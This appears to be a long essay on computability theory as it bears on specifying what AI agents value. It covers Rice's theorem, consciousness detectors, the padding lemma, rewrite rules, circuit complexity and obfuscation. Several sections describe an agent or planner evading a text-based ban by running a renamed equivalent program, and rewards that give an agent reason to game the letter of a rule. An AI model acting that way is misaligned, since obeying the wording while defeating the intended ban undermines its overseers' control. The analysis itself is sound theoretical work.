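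Hertel conjectures, without proof, that conscious detectors are impossible too. This can be proved if we also assume that merely plugging numbers into a polynomial is never conscious. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no procedure can decide which polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients have whole-number solutions. For any such equation, we can write a program that tries every possible solution in turn and runs K if it finds one. Under the added assumption, this program is conscious exactly when the equation has a solution. A perfect detector, conscious or not, could therefore decide which equations have solutions, so no perfect detector can exist. The added assumption is close to Hertel's own assumption that spreadsheets and word processors are not conscious. It could still be false if, for instance, checking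 a number that encodes the entire history of a mind were enough to bring that mind about.

Hertel also considers detectors that only have to determine whether a program is conscious during its first n steps. Such a detector is possible if we further assume that consciousness obeys laws of physics and that a powerful enough computer can simulate those laws and report which of them came into play. The detector simulates a physical computer running the program for n steps, and outputs "conscious" if the laws governing consciousness come into play.

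The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about simulation, which makes consciousness a property that one can check by examining a finite process, just as one can check whether a program runs for seven steps. Hertel admits that nobody could build the detector without first explaining how consciousness arises. The detector would also be conscious whenever it examined a conscious program, because it would be simulating one. An agent that used it to check programs for simulated agony would therefore cause that agony by checking.

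The last theorem is about faster detectors. Let k be the number of steps K takes, and let g be the number needed to connect the parts of a program like E. For every n greater than k + g, no detector that is never conscious can examine n steps of every program while using at most n − (k + g) steps itself. The proof is similar to the one above, but E now takes exactly n steps. If C answers early, E waits, and if C answers "conscious", E idles for k steps instead of running K.

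This theorem requires the detector to be unconscious and to take fewer than n steps. Hertel conjectures that either restriction alone would make detection impossible.

### Some functions but not others

Some people deny that only some programs are conscious. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is everywhere, so every program has it. Others hold that no machine can be conscious, in some cases because they identify consciousness with a soul. Hertel points out that either view makes detection trivial, because the detector can output "yes" for every program on the first view and "no" for every program on the second.

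Panpsychism may not help an agent much in practice, however. A panpsychist may think that all computations involve some experience but that some involve much more than others. Suppose the amount depends only on the function computed and is not the same for every function. Then there is a threshold that some functions meet and others don't, and Rice's theorem applies to the question of whether a program meets it.

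### Every program

People who build machines do not have to judge arbitrary programs. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that if the task were to control a highly intelligent machine that somebody handed to us, "we would be toast". The actual task is to design one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, where they suggest starting with components that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many programs that provably have the property. An agent that values squaring could start with S and allow changes such as renaming variables. T would qualify once someone proved that it computes squares.

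They also recommend building only machines that are sure to halt. Their example is a neural network that performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of L bits. Any property of its input-output behaviour is decidable, because one can run it on all 2^L possible inputs and check every output. This is rarely practical, since inputs of 300 bits would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ runs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

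The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates what this example supports. Melo and colleagues write that ensuring a system halts also makes its other properties decidable. That is true if input length is limited, as in their example, but without a limit, whether a program computes squaring is undecidable even for programs that halt on every input.

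Gumbau Mezquita objects that even finite machines pose a problem if the guarantee has to cover machines of every finite size. The objection relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program M, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete, halting run of M on a finite grid of times and memory cells. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if M halts. A procedure that could confirm every sentence true of all finite structures could therefore confirm, for each program that never halts, that it never halts, which is impossible. The objection is relevant to a machine that can rewrite itself into ever larger machines, but it does not refute Melo and colleagues' example, because the size of their network is fixed.

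Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any bad one with a safe default. If the judge is reliable, this guarantees good outputs from any machine that halts. But the judge acts only after the machine has finished, so it cannot prevent an hour of simulated agony during the computation.

Whether an agent can restrict itself to well-behaved programs depends on what it wants. An agent that wants squaring to take place can run S and ignore every program it does not understand. An agent that wants no simulation of agony to run anywhere has to judge programs written by other people, some of whom may be trying to deceive it. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions for another reason. They argue that a superintelligent machine could not help with problems such as epidemics and climate change unless it could run any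 program and take the state of the world as its input. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that their argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

### Always answering and never erring

An agent might escape the theorem if it could use something more powerful than an ordinary computer. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain that no classical computer can reproduce. Fox defends the opposite and more common view, that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system can. A quantum computer may be much faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer can simulate it given enough time. If Fox is right, even his most extreme example, a procedure that encodes a text in entangled particles, drops them into a black hole and decodes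 the radiation that comes out, would not decide which programs compute squaring.

Rice's theorem also rules out a randomized test that always halts and, for each program, gives the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds. If such a test existed, an ordinary procedure could go through the possible sequences of coin flips, add up the probability of each answer, and output the first answer whose total passes one half. This procedure would always be right, which the theorem shows is impossible.

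An agent might instead tolerate mistakes about particular programs. It would have to tolerate infinitely many, because a finite number could be fixed with a list of corrections. In a closely related theorem, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* shows that an extensional criterion, which accepts every program for certain functions, remains undecidable if it is changed to accept finitely many other programs as well.

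A test can make infinitely many mistakes without causing a disaster if most of them concern programs that nobody will ever run. But for an agent that wants to prevent agony, even one mistake could be terrible, so it may prefer a test that sometimes gives no answer, such as one of Yudkowsky's nonperson predicates.

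## Valuing the text of a program, and how rewriting defeats it

A test that only compares texts always gives an answer and never errs. To decide whether a program is S, a procedure compares its text with that of S, character by character, and stops at the first difference or at the end. It never runs the program, so it does not matter whether the program halts. It also never looks further than one character past the length of S, so even a severely bounded agent can run it. Any finite list of texts is just as easy to check. But somebody can change a program's text without changing anything else of interest.

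### The padding lemma

Changing the text is always possible, by a result called the padding lemma:

A single procedure can take the text of any program P and generate infinitely many other programs that compute the same function.

Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives a proof for register machines, a simple model of computation whose memory is a row of counters. Pick a counter that P does not use, add 1 to it k times, empty it again, and then run P. With S as P and k = 3, the result looks like this:

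```
input n
spare := 0
spare := spare + 1
spare := spare + 1
spare := spare + 1
while spare > 0:
    spare := spare − 1
r := n × n
output r
```

The method works for any P. A finite text contains only finitely many names, so the procedure can always find one that does not occur in P. The added lines always finish, and P never reads the spare variable, so the padded program halts on the same inputs as P and gives the same outputs. The text gets longer as k increases, so no two padded programs are identical.

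So no finite list of texts contains every program for squaring. A list of a billion forbidden texts still omits infinitely many squaring programs, and the procedure in the lemma can quickly produce one of them.

### Bans and rewards

Suppose an agent must never run S but needs to compute squares. It can obey the ban by running S' instead, which gives the same output as S on every input and the same trace apart from the names.

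Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever S runs, because whoever set up the reward wanted numbers to be squared. A programmer tidies the code by renaming n to k and r to q. The machine still squares numbers, but the reward stops. The agent now has a reason to spend effort changing the letters back, which doesn't affect the squaring.

Game theorists know the second failure well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's text before they choose. The program CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The recursion theorem allows it to refer to its own text. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting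 something else, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) still uses CliqueBot to show that mutual defection is not the only equilibrium once programs can read each other.

The cooperation is easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which the original defects against a copy with one added comment. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". CliqueBot could accept a list of texts instead of just one, but they call this brittle too, because somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list.

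CliqueBot's one real advantage is that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An agent can safely accept an exact text that it has checked beforehand, and rewriting then only makes it turn down some programs it would have liked. But if the agent uses the text to forbid something, a rewritten program can get through and do what the agent was trying to stop.

### Which text?

Identical program texts are guaranteed to compute the same function only if they run on the same machine. For example, S squares its input on a machine that reads × as multiplication but doubles it on one that reads × as addition.

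Real computers make this worse, because the text that a programmer writes is usually not the text that the processor executes. A compiler translates S into machine instructions, in which the names n and r normally do not appear. If the agent values the programmer's text, then a computer that runs the compiled program after the original is deleted contains nothing of value. If it values the machine instructions, S and S' will often count as the same, which is welcome, but S will count as different from itself when a different compiler translates it or the same compiler translates it for another processor. Many compilers also rewrite programs to make them faster, and may delete the padding because the spare variable never affects the output. Whether the padded program counts as S can therefore depend on a compiler setting.

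Computability theory doesn't help the agent pick out one language as the right one. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* cites a 1958 theorem of Hartley Rogers about languages that meet some mild conditions, such as being able to express every computable function and to interpret their own programs. Between any two such languages there is a mechanical one-to-one translation that preserves the function each program computes. But there are many such translations. For example, swapping S and S' before translating gives another one, which sends S to a different text. So there is no fact about which text in the other language is "the same text as S".

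The problem seems to disappear in some strange languages. Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that a language can have exactly one program for each computable partial function. The padding lemma is false in such a language. Rice's theorem is also false, because a program computes squaring exactly when its text matches that of the one squaring program, and we can check this by comparing the two texts.

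No procedure can translate ordinary programs into a Friedberg language, for a reason given as part of a short proof in *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems* (Moelius, 2012). If such a translation existed, two ordinary programs would compute the same function exactly when their translations were identical. An agent could then decide whether any program computes squaring by comparing its translation with that of S, but Rice's theorem rules this out. For the same reason, no compiler can reduce every program to the shortest program for the same function (with ties broken alphabetically).

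### Rewriting rules

A more modest repair is to keep an ordinary language and count two texts as the same when rules from a fixed list turn one into the other. Renaming variables is the obvious rule to begin with. Programs that differ only in this way are called alpha-equivalent, and it is easy to decide whether two programs are. Go through each program from the top, replace the first variable name that appears by v1 throughout, the next new one by v2, and so on, and then compare the texts. S and S' both become this:

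```
input v1
v2 := v1 × v1
output v2
```

T still has its loop, so the test distinguishes it from S. Many languages let one name stand for different variables in different parts of a program. In those languages the procedure must track where each variable is introduced, but it still always finishes.

An agent might also want to find S inside a much larger program. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives a fast algorithm for this. It computes a short fingerprint for every part of a program. Parts that differ only in their variable names get the same fingerprint, and parts that differ in other ways are very unlikely to share one. For a program of n symbols, the running time grows in proportion to n(log n)², where earlier methods were no better than n². For a million symbols, ignoring constant factors, that is about 400 million steps instead of a trillion.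 *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* (2024) reduces the time to n log n for a version that also accounts for what a part's variables refer to in the surrounding program.

Renaming does not remove padding, so the agent will want more rules. It might allow deleting a variable that never affects the output, swapping two lines that do not affect each other, or replacing k + k with 2 × k. Even when a single use of a rule is easy to check, it can be impossible to check whether some chain of rules leads from one program to another, because there is no limit on the chain's length.

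Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, prove this with two relations, each decidable using very little memory. For any Turing machine, one relation links its state at each even-numbered step to the next state, and the other does the same for odd-numbered steps. Both link a final state to a common endpoint. Either relation alone can trace only a single step, but alternating between them traces the machine's whole run, so its starting state is linked to the endpoint exactly when the machine halts. The combined relation is therefore undecidable.

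Whether a program p can be rewritten into a program q is still semi-decidable, as is any relation that comes from a list of rules whose individual steps a procedure can check. The procedure tries longer and longer chains of steps, and will find one from p to q if it exists. An agent that keeps adding rules may thus lose the guarantee of an answer, which was the main reason to look at the text.

### No list of rules is complete

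The loss might be worth it if the rules could link every two programs that compute the same function. A list of rules is sound if it never links programs that compute different functions, and complete if it links every two that compute the same one. The list may be infinite, provided that a program generates it.

No sound list of rewrite rules is complete. If one were, its rules would link a program to the squaring program S exactly when that program also computes squaring. A search through longer and longer chains of rules would then confirm every squaring program, but the Rice–Shapiro theorem implies that "computes squaring" is not semi-decidable. It follows that the set of pairs of programs that compute the same function is not semi-decidable either.

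The recursion theorem even gives a particular program that a given list misses. Call it G:

```
input n
search for n steps for a chain of rules from this program's own text to S
if the search has found one: output n × n + 1
otherwise: output n × n
```

Suppose there is a chain from G to S. The search finds it after some number of steps, and from then on G outputs wrong squares, so the list links two programs that compute different functions. A sound list therefore contains no chain from G to S, so the search never succeeds and G outputs the right square on every input. The agent can add a rule that links G to S, but the new list has its own G. The problem doesn't depend on programs that run forever, because G halts on every input.

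In *Equality of Streams is a Π⁰₂-Complete Problem*, Roşu proves a similar result for streams, which are infinite sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. A stream is in effect a function on the natural numbers, and a few equations are often enough to define one. One can define the stream above directly or by alternating elements from a stream of zeros and a stream of ones, and automatic methods can prove that the two definitions give the same stream. No such method is complete, though Roşu warns that the success of these methods on large and tricky examples may tempt one to think otherwise. Nor can any method confirm every case in which two definitions give different streams. Endrullis, Hendriks and colleagues (2014) reach the same conclusion about completeness for each of several ways of making the notion of a stream precise.

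Roşu advises looking for rules that work well on the examples one cares about. S and T need only one extra rule, which allows n × n to replace a loop that adds up the first n odd numbers. The rule is sound, but an agent that considers adding odd numbers a different activity from squaring will not want it. Incompleteness is a defect only if the agent wanted to treat all programs that compute the same function as the same.

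### Who has a motive to evade?

One can object that it is confused to call this evasion. An agent that sincerely values the text of S has no reason to run S' instead, just as a collector of first editions has no reason to want a reprint. If the agent sincerely dislikes only the text of S, it has no objection to S', so running S' does not evade its values.

If an agent really values the text of a program, I think renaming shows that the agent's values are odd, not that it will act against them.

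There can be good practical reasons to care about a program's text. Programs that read other programs, as CliqueBot does, may treat S and S' differently. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* describes a theorem that Mitchell Wand published in 1998 about a language in which programs can inspect each other's code. In that language, two programs are interchangeable in every setting only if they are identical up to renaming.

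Few people who write "never run S" care about the text itself, however. They chose it because of what happens when S runs, so the objection does not help them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives two examples of a similar gap between the stated goal and the intended one. A company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but measures the time they spend on the platform, so content that makes them angry or addicted scores well. A theorem prover delivers a correct proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Likewise, someone may ban one text as a proxy for banning simulated agony, but running a renamed program obeys the first ban and violates the second.

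A planning program can evade a ban on S without anyone intending it to. Suppose the program generates many plans, discards those that run S, and chooses the best of the rest. If the best plan of all used S, the same plan with S' in its place does equally well and is not discarded. The program will choose that plan if it comes up in the search, even if the program doesn't represent the ban as an obstacle to get around. The same problem arises with Yudkowsky's machine that models people in order to predict them. A list of forbidden models would rule out only those exact texts, and the machine could easily produce an equivalent model that nobody had listed.

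Other people may have reasons to rewrite a program that the agent lacks. If an agent pays them to stop running S, they can rename the variables, collect the money and run the renamed version. An agent that cares only about the text gets what it paid for, but it is easy to exploit, since anyone with a text editor can create or destroy what it values with almost no effort. Rewards for a particular text produce the opposite incentive, so a player who faces CliqueBot does best to submit an exact copy of it.

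Adding rewriting rules to a ban makes evasion harder, and a few rules may be enough to stop a careless opponent. But an opponent who knows the list of rules can write that list's program G, which squares every number and which the rules will never link to S.

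## When every program halts

Rice's theorem is about programs that have unlimited time and memory and can take inputs of any length. Real computers are finite, so one can object that the theorem does not apply to any machine an agent will encounter.

The objection is logically correct. A machine with b bits of memory, counting everything that can change while it runs, has 2ᵇ possible states. If it is still running after 2ᵇ steps, it must have repeated a state, and because each state always leads to the same next state, it will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such machines. If the length of the inputs is also limited, every extensional criterion is decidable too, as Melo and colleagues pointed out for their neural network.

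But 2ᵇ steps take a long time. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, so 2ᵇ has 2,467 digits.

### Checking every input

Suppose S and T run on a machine that stores every number in 64 bits. When a result is too large, the machine keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2⁶⁴. An agent could check whether S and T still compute the same function by running both on every input and comparing the outputs. There are 2⁶⁴ inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so at a billion comparisons a second this would take about 585 years.

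Even that estimate assumes every run is instantaneous. T goes through its loop n times on input n, so the full check needs about 2¹²⁷ rounds. At a billion rounds a second, that would take about 5 × 10²¹ years.

The algebraic proof that S and T agree works for remainders as well as for ordinary numbers, so they agree on every 64-bit input too. A huge number of cases doesn't make a question hard if the programs have a structure we can exploit.

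But no method can be quick for every program. Suppose the agent meets only programs that finish within t steps on every input, and it has a test that always reports in slightly fewer than t steps whether a program squares its input. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, someone can write a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The test is fast enough that this program still finishes within t steps, so the test is wrong about a program the agent could meet. A test that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as the slowest programs it checks.

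### Boolean circuits

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, usually treats bounded programs as Boolean circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of input bits and consists of gates connected by wires. Each gate computes the AND or OR of two bits, or the NOT of one. The wires never form a loop, so a circuit always finishes.

One can turn any program with bounded inputs and running time into a circuit, roughly by building a copy of the machine for each step. For 64-bit numbers, S becomes a multiplier with tens of thousands of gates. T becomes a chain of adders, one for each possible round. The chain would be far too long to build for 64-bit inputs, but 255 adders are enough for 8-bit ones.

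A program computes squaring if, for every n, *there is* a complete trace ending in n². For circuits, the "there is" quantifier is unnecessary, because we can run the circuit on n and check its output. The "for every n" quantifier remains, and it ranges over a finite but enormous set.

Complexity theorists call a procedure fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast procedure can check, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. Whether two circuits compute the same function is a coNP question, since any input on which they differ is a certificate for "no".

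It is also coNP-complete, which means that every other coNP question translates quickly into a case of it. The proof is a scaled-down version of the one that used X_M. Let C be any circuit with a single output bit. Circuit-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some input makes C output 1, and every NP question translates into a case of it. The circuit X_C squares its input, then flips the last bit of the result if C outputs 1 on the same input. X_C therefore computes squaring exactly when C never outputs 1. A fast test for squaring would give a fast procedure for every question in NP and coNP. P, the class of questions with fast procedures, would then equal NP, contrary to what most computer scientists have long believed.

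For years, the standard conjecture about how slow the worst cases must be was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the ETH held that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted it. The model's algorithm counts the solutions of any k-CNF formula in subexponential time. Such a formula is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of k given variables to have a given value.

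The refutation does not show that P equals NP or help a bounded agent. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is no different from exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Writing a circuit as a k-CNF formula also takes about one variable per gate, so the running time is subexponential in the number of gates rather than the number of inputs. A pair of squaring circuits may have tens of thousands of gates and only 64 inputs.

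### Hard cases made to order

An agent might hope never to meet the worst cases. Unfortunately, somebody who wants to confuse it can probably produce hard cases at will. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer text that no fast procedure can distinguish from coin flips. Let G be a generator that turns 256 bits into 512, fix a 512-bit text y, and consider this program:

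```
input n
if G(n) = y: output n × n + 1
otherwise: output n × n
```

If the programmer chose a secret seed s and set y to G(s), the program is wrong on the input s. If the programmer chose y by flipping 512 coins, the chance that any seed produces y is at most 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the program almost certainly computes squaring. An agent that could tell which kind of program it had could also distinguish the output of G from coin flips. The code hides nothing here. The agent can understand every line and still not know whether the program ever outputs a wrong square. (Random testing would almost never find s, although an agent may not care about one error among 2²⁵⁶ inputs.)

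Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

### A Rice's theorem for circuits

Some non-trivial extensional criteria for circuits are easy to decide, so an analogue of Rice's theorem stating that they are all hard would be false. For example, "outputs 0 on input 0" is extensional and non-trivial, and running the circuit once on input 0 decides it.

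In 1997, Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan avoided this counterexample by considering only counting properties. A counting property depends only on the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Any set A of natural numbers defines one, and a circuit has the property if that number is in A. For example, {0} defines the property of never outputting 1, and the set of odd numbers defines the property of outputting 1 on an odd number of inputs.

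Borchert and Stephan proved that every counting property is UP-hard, unless A is empty or contains every number. UP is the class of NP questions for which each "yes" has exactly one certificate. For example, "does m have a prime factor below k?" is in UP because the certificate can be the full list of prime factors of m, and every number has only one such list. "UP-hard" means that a fast procedure for deciding the property would give a fast procedure for every question in UP, and therefore a fast way to factor large numbers.

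The proof idea is simple when A is infinite and also leaves out infinitely many numbers. Some number ℓ is then in A while ℓ + 1 is not. Given a UP question, we can build a circuit that outputs 1 only on ℓ dummy inputs and on the certificate, if there is one. The count is ℓ if the answer is "no" and ℓ + 1 if it is "yes", so a test for the counting property answers the question.

This fails if a question can have several certificates, because ℓ + 2 may be in A again. Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended it to questions with at most k certificates, where k is any fixed number. Their circuit also outputs 1 on a number of extra inputs for each pair of certificates, each group of three, and so on. They choose these numbers one at a time so that the count is outside A whenever there is at least one certificate. This raises the lower bound from UP to UP_O(1), the class of all questions with a fixed limit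 on the number of certificates.

| Counts in A | Example | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many, but at least one | never outputs 1 | coNP-hard |
| All but finitely many, but not all | outputs 1 at least once | NP-hard |
| Infinitely many, with infinitely many left out | outputs 1 an odd number of times | UP_O(1)-hard |

Hemaspaandra and Rothe also asked whether every non-trivial counting property is hard for a larger class, SPP. In an SPP question, the number of certificates is 2ᵐ for "no" and 2ᵐ + 1 for "yes", where m is easy to compute. They proved SPP-hardness when a fast procedure can generate arbitrarily large numbers both inside and outside A, as with the odd numbers. If SPP-hardness held for finite sets A, an oracle for NP would be enough to answer every SPP question quickly, which they consider unlikely. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues,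 2017) reports that later work by Hemaspaandra and Mayur Thakur led to a version of Rice's theorem with NP-hardness.

"Computes squaring" is not itself a counting property, but the number of errors a circuit makes connects it to counting properties. The number of inputs on which X_C outputs a wrong square equals the number on which C outputs 1. Deciding whether a circuit squares correctly on all inputs corresponds to A = {0}. If the agent tolerates up to a thousand errors, A is the set of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, which is still finite, so the question is still coNP-hard.

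### Does it help to read the circuit?

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, suggest another way to scale down Rice's theorem. They count a property as trivial if a fast procedure can decide it just by running the circuit on inputs of its choice, as it can for "outputs 0 on input 0". They conjecture that every extensional property with a fast test is trivial in this sense. If they are right, any such property that can be decided quickly by reading the circuit can also be decided quickly by running it, knowing only its size.

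Impagliazzo and colleagues call this the Black-Box Hypothesis. It would be hard to prove because it implies that P is not equal to NP. Circuit-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1. Someone who can only run the circuit needs about 2ᵇ runs for b input bits, or about 2 to the power b/2 on a quantum computer. If reading the circuit does not help, Circuit-SAT has no fast procedure.

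The hypothesis may also be hard to refute. Suppose some property has a fast test that reads the circuit, and some function with a small circuit is highly sensitive, meaning that changing its output on any one of a vast number of inputs changes whether it has the property. (Squaring is an extreme example for the property "computes squaring", since changing any output changes the test's result.) We can then use the test to find out whether C ever outputs 1. A randomized method of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani converts C into a circuit that, if C ever outputs 1, has a reasonable chance of outputting 1 on exactly one input. We shift that input to a random place and flip the sensitive function's output there. If the test's result changes, C outputs 1 somewhere.

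In this way, Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that certain strong counterexamples to the hypothesis would make Circuit-SAT solvable in subexponential time, given some advice prepared in advance for each input length. In 2017, this was a reason to doubt that anyone would find such a counterexample soon, because the counterexample would refute a version of the ETH. The reason is weaker now that the ETH is false, but it still applies, because the new algorithm is subexponential only for k-CNF formulas, whereas the counterexample would give a subexponential algorithm for circuits in general.

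### Obfuscation

Programmers sometimes want to make code unreadable, for instance to sell a program without revealing its method. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it is hard to understand but still computes the same function. In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two founders of modern cryptography, proposed confusing readers by adding "unneeded variables and statements", as padding does to S.

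Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a virtual black box, meaning that anything a fast procedure can work out from its text, another fast procedure could work out just by running it. Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Let a and b be secret random texts, and consider two programs.

- C outputs b on the input a, and 0 on every other input.
- D takes the text of a program, runs it on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

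Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly never guess a, so they cannot tell C from a program that always outputs 0. But anyone who has C's code, however scrambled, can give it to D as an input. D outputs 1, because the scrambled program still outputs b on a. If C were the program that always outputs 0, D would output 0, so obfuscation cannot hide the difference. C and D can be combined into a single program that no obfuscator can protect, with one extra input bit to select which of them to run.

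For circuits, the scrambled C might be too long to fit into D's input, so the circuit version of D helps the user evaluate C one gate at a time on encrypted bits. This requires a one-way function, but any efficient obfuscator would provide one, so the proof that efficient virtual black boxes are impossible needs no further assumptions. The paper also constructs a family of circuits whose original text one can reconstruct from *any* circuit for the same function, although running the circuit does not reveal even one particular bit of that text.

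This result shows that reading a program can make an otherwise infeasible question easy for an agent with limited time, even though, by the Rice–Shapiro theorem, reading does not let an agent with unlimited time confirm any additional extensional criteria. If one-way functions exist, the result also refutes a variant of the Black-Box Hypothesis in which a test only has to be right about certain circuits. It does not refute the original hypothesis, which requires a right answer for every circuit.

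Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and propose a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no fast procedure can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the circuits' size.

One slow obfuscator of this kind goes through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original. Two equivalent circuits of the same size therefore produce identical outputs. A fast version would be useful to an agent with an extensional criterion, which could test such circuits for equivalence by comparing the text of their outputs.

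Indistinguishability obfuscation is a serious problem for an agent with an intensional criterion. Suppose the agent values multiplying but not adding up odd numbers, and has a fast test for the difference. If we pad circuits for S and T on 8-bit inputs to the same large size and obfuscate both, the test must accept the two obfuscated circuits with practically the same probability. Otherwise, it would be a fast way to tell them apart, which the obfuscator rules out.

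The same applies to two circuits of equal size, one that simulates an hour of agony before squaring its input and one that does harmless busywork before squaring it. After obfuscation, no fast test for agony can give reliably different results for the two. Obfuscation may not preserve the agony, since the obfuscated circuit may go through quite different steps. But if the agony remains in one circuit and is absent from the other, every fast test will either miss it or report it in the harmless circuit.

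### Do the assumptions still hold?

Barak and colleagues saw only a "very slight" hope of achieving indistinguishability obfuscation. Nearly two decades later, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed it for all circuits of polynomial size, assuming that four problems are hard:

- **Learning with errors (LWE):** solving linear equations modulo a prime when every equation is off by a small random amount.
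- **Learning parity with noise (LPN):** solving linear equations modulo a prime when most are exact but a small fraction are completely wrong.
- **Local pseudorandom generators:** distinguishing a generator's output from coin flips when each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, and the output is longer than the seed by a certain margin.
- **SXDH:** distinguishing gᵃᵇ from a random element, given g, gᵃ and gᵇ, in either of two groups linked by a special map called a pairing. In practice, these groups come from elliptic curves.

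Each problem has to be hard even for an attacker that runs for time 2^(kᶜ), where k is the size of the problem and c is some constant above 0.

Refuting the ETH is directly relevant to local generators, because finding the seed amounts to solving a k-CNF formula. But a subexponential algorithm need not break the assumption. For example, 2^(k/log k) is subexponential, yet for any c below 1 it exceeds 2^(kᶜ) when k is large enough.

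In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the geometric structures behind LWE, reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a quantum attack on some structured versions of LWE, which are more efficient but have extra algebraic regularities. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as about n to the power log n for the simplest family, where n measures the size of the structured part. This is far less than exponential, but the attack would still take far too much computation to break the standards now in use. Jain and colleagues use ordinary, unstructured LWE. Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on unstructured lattices, and Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports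 that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

SXDH is the most doubtful of the four. A large quantum computer could break it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. The statement doesn't name the systems, and the companies are withholding their methods. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that one cryptographer inferred from a government checklist that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably weaker than people thought, while a security firm read the same checklist as making no such claim. Even if the inference is right, the weakness might not extend to SXDH, which is about curves with pairings and sizes that grow without limit. Outsiders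 cannot currently check whether it does.

*Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several other constructions that aim to resist quantum attackers, including one from 2025 based on a new variant of LWE and on NTRU, an older lattice problem. NTRU normally uses structured lattices, so the new quantum attack may be relevant to it, although CIRG does not mention NTRU by name.

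If every known obfuscator failed, an agent might again be able to tell a disguised S from a disguised T. But if LWE is hard, the agent would still have no fast way to confirm that the program built around G computes squaring, because the hardness of LWE alone is enough to construct a one-way function and therefore a suitable G.

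## Criteria between the text and the function

To avoid both undecidability and evasion by renaming, an agent seems to need a criterion that ignores variable names but still distinguishes S, which multiplies, from T, which adds. Computer scientists have proposed several precise definitions of "the same algorithm" that do this.

People who work with programs use different standards for when two programs count as the same. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* gives three examples. Someone checking that a program is correct looks only at what it does, while someone studying complexity also looks at the time and memory it uses. A computer virus may search for an exact pattern in the code, regardless of what the code is for.

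### Matching programs step by step

Yuri Gurevich's abstract state machines allow a very fine comparison of programs. Such a machine repeats a list of updates until nothing changes. Its state is a set of objects with named values and functions, such as a value named r that equals 16. Two machines are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same states, initial states and rule for getting from each state to the next. In 2000 Gurevich proved that every algorithm that meets a few postulates, chiefly that it does a limited amount of work in each step, is behaviourally equivalent to some such machine.

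By this definition S and S' are different, because the states of S contain a value named r, which is named q in the states of S'. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007), which extends the definition to algorithms that query their environment as they run, also requires the names to match. An agent can fix this by allowing one-to-one renaming, so that S and S' count as the same. T is still different, because it goes through its loop n times where S does one multiplication.

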